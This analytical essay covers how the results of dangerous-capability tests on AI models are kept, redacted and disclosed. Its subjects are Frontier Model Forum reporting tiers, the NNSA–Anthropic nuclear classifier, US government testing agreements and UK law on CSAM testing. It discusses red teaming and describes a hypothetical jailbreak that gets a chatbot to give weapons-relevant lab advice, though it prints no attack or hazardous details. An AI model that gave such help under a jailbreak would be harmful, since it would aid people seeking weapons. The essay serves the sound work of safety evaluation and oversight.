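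Public guidance on protecting these results is thin. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists "security readiness" among the qualities of a good outside assessor. It calls for strict data handling protocols, confidentiality agreements and robust access controls, and says assessors should show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any. These requirements are sensible, but the paper doesn't set out what a protocol should contain. Even the UK AI Security Institute, a well-funded government tester, was still improving the security of its dangerous-capability evaluations on 1 October 2026, when it published an update on recent changes and remaining work.

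SecureBio, the nonprofit that has tested several models before their release, publishes the principles it follows in every assessment. Under these principles, it keeps some test questions entirely to itself and doesn't give developers the answers to its other private questions. It reports only summary scores, so that a developer can't work out which questions its model failed and train on them. The principles don't cover how SecureBio stores transcripts, who may open them or when it deletes them.

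A good custody agreement would start with a list of named people who have access to the files, because a term like "authorized staff" can grow to include a whole department without anyone deciding that it should. The list should cover graders, outside reviewers and the engineers who run the storage system, since engineers with full access can also read the files. SecureBio's principles, OpenAI's account of its 2024 study and the Frontier Model Forum's papers include neither such a list nor the number of people who typically have access.

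Storing the prompt, the answer and the expert's assessment of the answer separately would limit the damage from a theft. A custodian could keep them in three places under a shared reference number, with different people allowed into each. Someone who stole only the answers would have text of unknown quality. The engineers who rerun old attacks on new models need the prompts but not the expert's notes. NIST's 2008 guide also recommends isolated storage, but for the results as a whole.

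Logs would show who opened each record and when. They wouldn't stop an authorized person from photographing a screen, which is presumably why OpenAI confiscated phones in 2024, but after a leak the custodian could work out who had seen the text. Someone other than the main users should review the log, because the people who open the most files can also most easily justify opening them. None of the policies above mentions such a log.

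Deletion is harder to settle, because people may need to check a finding long after the test. A practical rule would set two deletion dates. The custodian would delete the answer and the expert's detailed notes soon after grading and any outside review. It would delete the prompt later, perhaps after years, once nobody needs it to test new models. An exception for disputes would keep a contested record until the parties resolve them. Neither OpenAI in 2024 nor SecureBio gives either date, and without one the default is to keep everything, since storage costs little and deletion takes effort.

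### Redaction that leaves something to check

Before others see a record or report, SecureBio redacts, or removes, material that is an information hazard or protected intellectual property. To decide what is hazardous, it consults outside experts or checks the material against a list of topics that models should refuse to discuss. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains where the list comes from. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts by hand and approved them by consensus over three rounds. They put 249 in a category that models should refuse for everyone. A written list is better than one editor's instinct because two people can apply it and compare their answers.

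Evaluators also withhold information for reasons unrelated to weapons. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* explains that the institute keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for openness but accepts "selective disclosure" where details could enable misuse, compromise safety or make the test less valid. These reasons are fair, but readers can't tell from a redaction alone whether it hides a pathogen, a test question or an embarrassing number, so evaluators should label each redaction with its reason. SecureBio partly addresses this by stating whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also gives developers no authority to redact results to hide poor performance.

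In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. They argue that developers' reports often omit basic facts about how a test worked. Several of the criteria cover facts that are safe to publish, such as the number of questions, the exact model version and the active safeguards, so information hazards don't justify leaving them out.

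For the dangerous parts, they give an invented example of a redacted question and answer. It blanks out the pathogen and the procedures but leaves the structure of the question visible. The example gives approximate lengths for two of the gaps in the answer, 600 and 450 words, and ends by placing the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty within the test. Readers can see what kind of task it was and how much detail the answer contained, but they cannot judge whether the answer was correct.

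McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend that developers show the withheld details to an independent party, such as a government safety institute, and print that party's statement in the report. Under their standard, a developer that does this loses no marks for the omission. This seems the best available compromise, provided that the statement is specific. A useful statement would go beyond "We reviewed the evaluation" and give the number of transcripts the reviewer read, who chose them, and whether the reviewer agreed with the grades. The reviewer could read the transcripts on the custodian's machines to avoid creating another copy.

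The custodian could also publish a cryptographic hash of each record, a short string of characters computed from the full text. A later reviewer could recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had since altered the record. The custodian should add random characters to the text before computing the hash, so that outsiders can't test guesses against it. This check would reveal later tampering, but not an error in the original grading or a transcript that the developer had left out. Once the custodian deletes the record, nobody can use the hash to check anything.

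McCaslin and colleagues designed the standard mainly for benchmarks, and they caution that it isn't sufficient for red teaming or uplift studies. Official guidance has a similar gap. In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) urged national safety institutes to help set norms for reporting chemical and biological tests. In July 2026, the institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published joint advice for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It excludes red teaming and uplift studies, though the network may address them later. Neither the standard nor the joint advice tells testers how to report a working attack and the dangerous answer it produces, and red teaming is the kind of test most likely to yield both together.

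### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (18 March 2025), an industry proposal that includes red teaming, sorts information from biological tests by who should see it. The brief draws on expert discussions and reflects the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member companies. It covers both information hazards and attention hazards, which arise when a report makes people aware of a possible misuse even without explaining how to carry it out. Under its cautious default, information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this will do no harm.

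| Tier | Normally here | Normally here, but depends on the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Research question; scientific domain; high-level evaluation methods; methods and results for public benchmarks; participant profile; study limitations | Models tested; task examples; analysis methodology; key high-level findings |
| 2. Trusted networks | In-depth evaluation methods | Fully specified threat models; detailed analysis and interpretation of results; high-level model enhancements |
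| 3. Private | Training data; private datasets | Specific model vulnerabilities |

Trusted networks include relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators. The private tier is for those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, national security agencies.

The items in the last column can be shared more or less widely, depending on what they contain. A task example should be published only if it contains nothing hazardous. A headline finding can usually be published, unless it confirms a new biological threat or an exploitable flaw. A threat model is normally shared with trusted networks, but should stay mostly private if the potential harm is very great. Model enhancements are additions, such as extra tools or further training, that improve a model's performance in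 a test. Many of the experts wanted to publish these, but they didn't reach a consensus, so the brief suggests publishing only general facts such as the hours of work involved.

For a specific vulnerability, the Frontier Model Forum suggests wider sharing after the developer has fixed it, or after a preset time, "e.g., 12 months". This is more permissive than Anthropic's bounty NDA, which covers jailbreaks even after a fix. Read literally, it would let an evaluator share a flaw more widely after a year even if the developer had done nothing about it. Security researchers use such deadlines to put pressure on slow companies, but doing this with a biological jailbreak would put the public at risk. When the time runs out, it would be safer to extend private access to a regulator or another evaluator.

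The brief also recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies private or within trusted networks. Hong and colleagues published a good deal about their methods, with the approval of an advisory board that included a representative of the Forum. This is compatible with the brief, because its recommendations are general and the trial used harmless tasks. Researchers who choose a good substitute task can publish much more.

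### Sorting one finding through the tiers

Suppose an outside team tests a chatbot that is already on sale and finds a jailbreak. The jailbreak gets the chatbot to solve a laboratory problem that usually stops beginners in one weapons scenario. It works in 26 of 40 attempts, two specialists agree that the chatbot's advice is sound, and the developer hasn't yet fixed the flaw. Under the brief, different readers would receive different parts of this finding.

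| Part of the finding | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| The question of whether a chatbot can help a beginner past a laboratory obstacle | Public, if the wording doesn't give away the scenario |
| The field of biology | Public, though the team may withhold the exact specialty |
| The format: red teaming, 40 attempts, two graders | Public |
| The testers' qualifications | Public, perhaps only in general terms |
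| The test's limitations, such as covering only one version of the chatbot | Public |
| The name of the chatbot | Unclear |
| The success rate of 26 in 40 | Public after a fix |
| A sample question | Public with the hazardous details blanked out; otherwise trusted networks or private |
| The specialists' account of which advice mattered and why | Trusted networks |
| The full weapons scenario | Trusted networks, or private if the potential harm is very great |
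| The extra tools the team gave the chatbot | Trusted networks, though the hours of work may be public |
| The team's unpublished set of questions | Private |
| The jailbreak | Private until a fix or a preset time |
| The full transcripts | No rule |

The brief gives conflicting guidance on whether to name the chatbot. One passage recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help. Another advises against disclosing that a particular model has an exploitable flaw that could significantly increase biological risk. This chatbot fits both descriptions. Withholding the name until the flaw is fixed seems wiser, because knowing which product to attack would save a criminal a lot of time, and outside experts can do little to repair a model that only its developer controls.

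Before the fix, the public could learn that a test had taken place and how it worked, but not its results. The team could tell trusted contacts that a chatbot had this kind of flaw, as long as it didn't reveal the product or the method. Other developers could then check their own models.

The transcripts have no tier because the brief classifies the information that goes into a report, and a transcript is the raw material for one. Each transcript contains the jailbreak, the hazardous question and the answer, so it should presumably be at least as restricted as the most sensitive of the three. But even the private tier governs only disclosure. The brief doesn't specify who should store the 40 transcripts, whether the evaluator and the developer should both have copies, or when either should delete them. The 12-month suggestion would be a poor guide to deletion, since the laboratory advice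 would still be hazardous after any fix.

### When a developer reports that a capability is absent

Redacted test results are hardest for outsiders to check when they are reassuring. Suppose a developer announces that its model can't meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon, but withholds the questions, the answers and the scoring. Readers can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the testers questioned it poorly. The developer is likely to recheck a false alarm, since it costs the company money, but a false reassurance may go unnoticed until someone misuses the model.

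The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more openness about every category of information when a developer makes an "inability safety claim". They argue that such a claim needs outside review, and that publication is less risky because evaluators have looked for the dangerous capability and found it absent. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

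The first half of the argument is stronger than the second. A dangerous question is still dangerous if a model fails to answer it, and the grading rubric contains the correct answer however badly the model did. If the developer is wrong about the model's inability, publishing details of the test is worse, because the model could help someone with the task they describe. Any extra disclosure should therefore cover the effort behind the test. Developers can publish how long the testers tried, which safeguards were off, what tools the model had and how well skilled people scored on the same questions, without revealing any questions or answers.

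Both human studies show how much this kind of detail can change a reader's view. Hong and colleagues published their trial's chance of detecting an effect, which keeps readers from taking its result, 5.2 percent against 6.6 percent, as proof of safety. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that difference and not corrected for multiple comparisons. A reader who saw only "not statistically significant" would have been more reassured than the data justified.

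Developers can also commit to how they will interpret test results before seeing them. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence against a capability, and that any higher score would call for more testing. The developer can't change the threshold after a disappointing score. The threshold reveals nothing useful to an attacker, but outsiders still have to trust that the questions were hard enough in the right way.

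If disclosure tiers depend on the result, so that developers publish more when a model does badly and less when it does well, the amount withheld gives information about how well the model did. An attacker comparing two reports could guess that the more heavily redacted one describes the more useful model, which is an attention hazard of the kind the tiers are meant to prevent. A developer could avoid this by deciding before the test which details to withhold and keeping to that list whatever the result, but it would then publish less about weak models than it safely could.

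An independent reviewer who reads the full record could ease most of these problems, but repeating the test provides better evidence. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that exact replication may be impossible when the methods are sensitive or the equipment is too secret to share, and governments classify some results. Where replication isn't possible, it is important that the reviewer can disagree publicly. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe any notable disagreements about how to interpret the results. SecureBio goes further by publishing its own report or statement alongside the developer's when it considers disclosure appropriate, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary of SecureBio's findings.

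## Nuclear weapons questions and testers with security clearances

US law may forbid a tester to share a model's answer about nuclear weapon design with anyone, including the developer who paid for the test. The people who know whether the answer is right generally can't discuss it with anyone who lacks a security clearance. By contrast, a private biologist can grade a dangerous answer about a virus, store it securely and describe it in a redacted report.

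### Information that starts out secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. According to the encyclopedia article *Restricted Data*, the phrase "all data" has led people to conclude that the category includes information that no government agency produced.

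Under the “born secret” doctrine, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a student works it out alone. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that most other secrets start out unclassified and stay so until an official classifies them. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear bomb on paper from public sources. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute.

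What counts as Restricted Data can also change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* describes a request to Congress for the power to return some weapons information to that category after it has been removed. A private tester can recognize the general subject but can't be sure which details the government still considers secret.

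The criminal penalties depend on the person's state of mind. They apply to anyone who communicates, receives or tampers with Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. A hired tester intends the opposite, which ought to be a good defense. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

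The government tried this in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public information and interviews. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before, and a judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case later that year, after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine.

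A language model also combines public sources, and Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a court would hold one liable for communicating Restricted Data. They add that the judge in 1979 seemed to infer "reason to believe" from the danger of the information itself. On that reading, a company that had publicly warned about nuclear risks from AI would struggle to plead ignorance.

Their conclusion seems too confident, since it rests on one preliminary ruling that doesn't bind other courts. It is also unsettled who "communicates" when a model answers a question, and whether a faulty design counts as data about a weapon. Zhang and Henderson leave open how secrecy would apply to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They suggest that weights anyone can download might be secret as soon as they encode the information. If the developer keeps the weights private and filters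 the answers, perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

A prosecutor would probably have little interest in a tester who reported a dangerous answer in good faith, but a careful lawyer would not want a contract to depend on that. The safest rule for a private tester is to stop before the model gives any weapons design details. Stopping there prevents the tester from learning whether the model can produce them.

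Private testing of nuclear questions has therefore mostly had to exclude dangerous answers. Testers can check whether a model refuses, because a refusal contains no secret. They can also use questions with harmless answers, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it included nuclear weapons among the subjects of its first jailbreak bounty. They can't grade a dangerous answer, because a cleared expert who told them it would work would be confirming a secret.

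### How Anthropic and the NNSA divided the work

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, employs people who can grade such an answer. Anthropic began working with the NNSA in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in what the company calls a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the arrangement public in November 2024. A month earlier, President Biden had told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

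Neither side has published the number of testers, the questions or the answers. It isn't public whether Claude ever produced Restricted Data, or whether Anthropic's staff would have been allowed to know if it had. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes more than a year of joint work on deploying Claude safely in top secret environments, but that work may be broader than the red teaming.

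The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA drew on its red teaming to write the list and kept it at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's staff, who used it to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.

The two sides then had to test the classifier, but the NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some harmful and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on their findings and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new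 tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

This worked because a classifier can detect what a person is trying to learn without containing the correct answer. A librarian who can't build a bomb can still notice that somebody keeps asking for bomb designs. The NNSA could therefore share its judgment about which questions are suspicious without sharing the knowledge needed to answer them.

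### What the classifier's scores mean

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Anthropic doesn't give the split between harmful and benign prompts, but these figures imply that about 73 percent were harmful. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the errors made up 3.8 percent of all prompts and 5.2 percent of the harmful ones (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73).

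Only around 80 of the roughly 300 prompts were benign. Zero false positives out of 80 is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.7 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Even a much lower rate would matter on a service with many users. If ten of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were malicious, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the innocent ones would produce about 1,000 false alarms for the nine or ten real cases it caught.

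The prompts were also synthetic and derived from the NNSA's examples. The test shows that the classifier's labels match the agency's judgment in fairly clear cases. It is weaker evidence that the classifier would catch an attacker who disguises the request or spreads it over several accounts.

By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experiment. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

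The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic set in one respect, because nobody had written the prompts to test the classifier. But Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts the red teamers sent or how many the classifier missed, and it gives no error rates for real traffic.

Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and it later cited the classifier when it announced a broader partnership with the Energy Department. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson who said the Energy Department was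 reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology. Neither Anthropic nor the department appears to have announced whether the nuclear testing continued after the review.

Relying on one agency has a serious weakness. A developer that has a dispute with a private testing firm can hire another, but the NNSA has no equivalent. A disagreement about autonomous weapons could therefore end tests that both sides considered useful.

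### What the government agreements disclose

Other government testers cover a wider range of subjects. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks before release. The institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

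NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, the center had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

According to the announcement, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. This could give nuclear specialists access to models from companies that have no arrangement with the NNSA, although the announcement doesn't name the agencies. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that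 were still unreleased.

NIST's announcement doesn't cover who holds the transcripts after testing, when they are deleted, or whether a developer sees everything the testers found on its model. NIST promises information sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can apparently decline to fix a problem. Six days after the announcement, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had taken down its announcement of the agreements.

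Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that the company gave US and UK government red teamers direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they could see how close an attack had come to triggering a filter. At critical times the teams were in touch every day. Anthropic credits this sustained access with uncovering more complex flaws than a single test would have. The document covers the search for weaknesses in safeguards but doesn't set out terms for keeping hazardous answers.

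### Less publication in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. Developers may volunteer their models up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, so a company could hand over its model and never see the full findings. This process is the clearest public example of who controls a classified result, although its benchmarks don't measure nuclear knowledge.

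A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart still published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But by November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

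The public record on the main arrangements looks like this:

| | NNSA and Anthropic | CAISI's agreements | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nuclear weapons | National security risks in general | Hacking |
| Setting | A secure environment | Classified where needed | Classified |
| What the developer gets | Risk indicators and checks on its classifier | Feedback, in unpublished detail | Whatever the NSA director chooses to share |
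| What the public gets | The classifier's scores | Some reports, mainly on Chinese models, and few since June | No published results |

A member of each party in Congress objected. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing as much as possible, because published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Budd supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements and why officials had blocked its reports. Khanna also noted that one director had lasted four days and the next about three months. Neither letter appears to have received a public reply.

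The administration has a reasonable case for withholding some results. A hostile government can learn which model to steal or attack from a report that a named model can find a certain kind of flaw or reveal a certain fact about warheads. The disclosure tiers that the Frontier Model Forum proposed for biology would also keep much of this information private.

That argument doesn't extend to the rules of the tests. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that when the administration finished the voluntary testing framework in August, a White House official gave no immediate details of how it would report the results or which measures it would use. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for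 the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House cyber office later declined to produce key documents anyway.

NIST published a full template for rules of engagement in 2008 without making government networks easier to break into. The White House could similarly publish who runs the tests, how long they keep a model and how a developer can dispute a result, while keeping the questions secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that the public shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

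### Which tests only cleared people can run

Testers with security clearances can ask a model real nuclear weapons questions, continue past the first worrying answer, compare the results with classified knowledge, and store them on a system built for classified information. The law makes these steps very risky for everyone else.

There are few nuclear weapons experts with security clearances, and they have other jobs. The NNSA red-teamed Claude for a year before it and Anthropic began building defenses, and developers now release major models every few months. Few of the best jailbreakers are likely to have clearances, since they tend to come from security firms, universities and online communities. A nuclear physicist may know exactly what to ask but give up after the model refuses a few times.

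Private and cleared testers could divide the work. Private testers could look for universal jailbreaks using harmless questions or questions from other fields, and the developer could pass each working method to cleared testers to try on real nuclear questions. This way, no private tester would need to see answers to nuclear weapons questions, and the cleared testers wouldn't have to invent their own attacks. The cleared testers could send back a short finding, such as whether the weakness needs an urgent fix, if that finding is unclassified. No published agreement describes such a procedure, though the agreements may allow it.

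Smaller developers may not know whom to call. Zhang and Henderson argue that private conversations with officials might work for a handful of large companies but not for everyone who will soon build capable models. They want the government to publish clear thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, and a process for getting it tested. The process seems easy to publish, but a precise threshold is harder because a list of the facts a model must not contain would be a guide to the secrets.

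Testing before release matters most for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. A US developer could volunteer such a model for testing, but a Chinese developer has little reason to. The NNSA can download a foreign model and test it without anyone's permission, but only after its release, when everyone else can download it too.

Zhang and Henderson end by questioning whether restricting information is the right tool, given how far Phillips and Morland got without AI. Phillips had designed his bomb to argue for stronger safeguards on plutonium. A chatbot can't supply plutonium, and a state that can produce it probably employs physicists already. Gaps in red teaming on nuclear weapons may therefore do less harm than similar gaps in biology, where the materials are easier to get. Outsiders can't check this because they have no test results.

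## Child sexual abuse material: when the output itself is a crime

Almost anyone who makes or holds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) commits a crime, whatever their purpose, and a developer's permission is no defense. By contrast, a physicist with a security clearance may read a model's answer about a warhead, because the government decides who handles its secrets.

### What UK law forbids

Three statutes cover most abuse images in England and Wales. The Protection of Children Act 1978 forbids making or distributing indecent photographs of anyone under 18, and the maximum sentence is ten years. It also covers "pseudo-photographs", which the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes as images that appear to be photographs, including those made by AI. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 forbids possessing either kind, so a realistic indecent AI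 image of a child who doesn't exist is illegal to make and to keep. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 forbids possessing certain sexual drawings and cartoons of children.

English courts have held that a person "makes" a child sexual abuse image just by downloading a copy. A tester who got a model to generate one would be unlikely to succeed in arguing that the model had made it. Testers could commit an offense even while testing for something else. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images online and gets them removed, points out in *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that people who test AI products could break the law if they inadvertently created criminal images.

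The 1978 act has a narrow defense for someone who needs to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could argue that a safety test prevents crime, but it would have to persuade a court of this after creating the image. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) allows for this uncertainty by describing companies as either legally blocked from testing or facing "significant legal risk". *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is more absolute. It calls creating or possessing the material illegal "in all contexts", and a careful company would act as if AISI were right.

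### What developers test instead

Most companies have had to use methods that AISI calls "indirect and imperfect". A developer can search its training data for abuse images, check whether a model refuses written requests while its image generator is disconnected, test its filters on lawful sexual content involving adults, and watch for misuse after release.

Searching training data for abuse images can work well without the researcher looking at any images. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public collection of links to images that developers had used to train image generators. He compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images and passed suspected matches to child protection organizations that could lawfully verify them. They confirmed more than 1,000. But this kind of search mostly finds images that someone has already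 identified, and a model trained without abuse images may still produce them, because it can combine things it learned separately.

A model's written refusals are also weak evidence of what images it would produce. It may refuse an explicit request and still produce an illegal image in response to a vaguer one, or it may accept a request that a later filter would have blocked. The tester has to stop before the image exists, so they can't tell whether an accepted request would have led to an illegal image. Tests on adult content, like other substitute tasks, are an unreliable guide because the developer may have trained the model to treat adult content differently from child sexual abuse material.

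The inability to test matters most after a repair. A developer that has learned of a weakness can retrain the model and add a filter, but it can't lawfully repeat the original attack to check whether the repair worked. The Home Office memorandum also states that, under the law as it stood, developers could neither identify when safeguards failed nor verify that their interventions were effective.

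Companies' public promises reflect these limits. In April 2024, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI signed principles drawn up by two nonprofits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The companies promised to stress-test their models for the ability to produce CSAM "within the bounds of law", which rules out the most direct test. OpenAI says it compares uploaded images with known abuse material, uses a Thorn classifier to look for new material, and reports what it finds to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

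An outside tester with an ordinary account also risks more than a suspension, because the developer may include their details in a report of this kind to an organization that works with the police.

### The technology testing defense

The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorize some testing of tools built to generate abuse images. On 12 November 2025 the government proposed replacing that power with a broader one. In the *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), the Home Office minister responsible wrote that the new power would also cover other forms of child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming, as well as extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent.

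The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and the amendments became sections 111 and 112 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, make regulations that give authorized testers a defense to certain offenses. The purpose of the testing must be to investigate whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or whether it can be used to create it. The first purpose would suit an investigator who has obtained an offender's tool, and the second would suit a developer with an ordinary image generator.

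The defense can cover anything done "in the course of, or in connection with" such a test. That phrase is probably broad enough to cover storing an image briefly or showing it to a second specialist. Whether it covers using the images to train a filter is less clear, since training isn't testing. An earlier power, since replaced, expressly mentioned retaining information. The regulations should settle both points, because testers shouldn't have to risk prison on their reading of the phrase.

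Section 112 lists the offenses. The list for England and Wales is below, and there are separate ones for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

| Subject | Offenses to which the defense can apply |
|---|---|
| Indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children | Protection of Children Act 1978, section 1(1)(a) to (c); Criminal Justice Act 1988, section 160(1) |
| Other prohibited images of children | Coroners and Justice Act 2009, section 62 |
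| Tools made or adapted to generate abuse images | Sexual Offences Act 2003, section 46A |
| Advice on sexually abusing children | Serious Crime Act 2015, section 69 |
| Intimate images of adults, real or fake | Sexual Offences Act 2003, sections 66B(1), 66E(1) and 66F(1) and (2) |
| Extreme pornography, and pornography showing strangulation or suffocation | Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, sections 63 and 67A |
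| Obscene publications and indecent messages | Obscene Publications Act 1959, section 2; Communications Act 2003, section 127(1) |

The list extends beyond pictures. A chatbot that produces only text could still write advice for an abuser, and a tester who kept that text might be committing an offense.

However, the list omits two offenses created by the same act: possessing pornography that shows sex between relatives, and possessing pornography that shows sexual activity with someone who is, or is pretending to be, under 16. Many images of the second kind would also count as indecent images of children, but one of an adult pretending to be 15 might not. Neither offense was in force in August 2026, so ministers could still add both to the list by regulation before they take effect.

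### Who may test, and what happens if they break the rules

Section 111 doesn't limit authorization to a particular kind of organization. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF. AISI expects the government to authorize only a small number of organizations. According to the Home Office memorandum, ministers could also authorize people in their own departments.

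The regulations may attach conditions to an authorization or leave the Secretary of State to set them case by case. They may also allow ministers to change, suspend or withdraw an authorization and to charge fees to cover the cost of running the system. Breaches can be penalized, including through new criminal offenses punishable only by a fine. The memorandum justifies these offenses by the sensitivity of the material and the risk that an authorized tester will substantially fail to follow the safety conditions.

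The act leaves to the regulations whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defense. If any breach removed it, a laboratory that filed a log a day late could in theory be prosecuted under the 1978 act, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. But if breaches never removed it, someone who deliberately copied images might argue that they could only be fined. A sensible rule would remove the defense for serious breaches, such as taking material off the site, and use fines for administrative ones.

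Parliament has to approve the regulations, but it has no vote on individual authorizations. The Home Office calls choosing the testers and setting their conditions "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". Ministers can therefore act quickly when a new kind of tool appears, but the public may not learn who the testers are or what rules they follow unless ministers publish this information.

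The power also covers Scotland and Northern Ireland. UK ministers must consult the Scottish government before making rules on matters that the Scottish Parliament could legislate for, but they don't need its consent. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records a committee's questions about this. The Scottish government replied that a separate power could delay the approval of testers based in Scotland. The UK government worried that different rules would create legal uncertainty for testers who work across the UK.

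### In force since June, but not yet usable

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026. That gave ministers the power to create a defense, but it didn't give anyone a defense. Several steps remain before the first lawful test:

1. Ministers consult the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice.
2. They draft the regulations, and both Houses of Parliament approve them.
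3. The Secretary of State authorizes an organization and sets its conditions.

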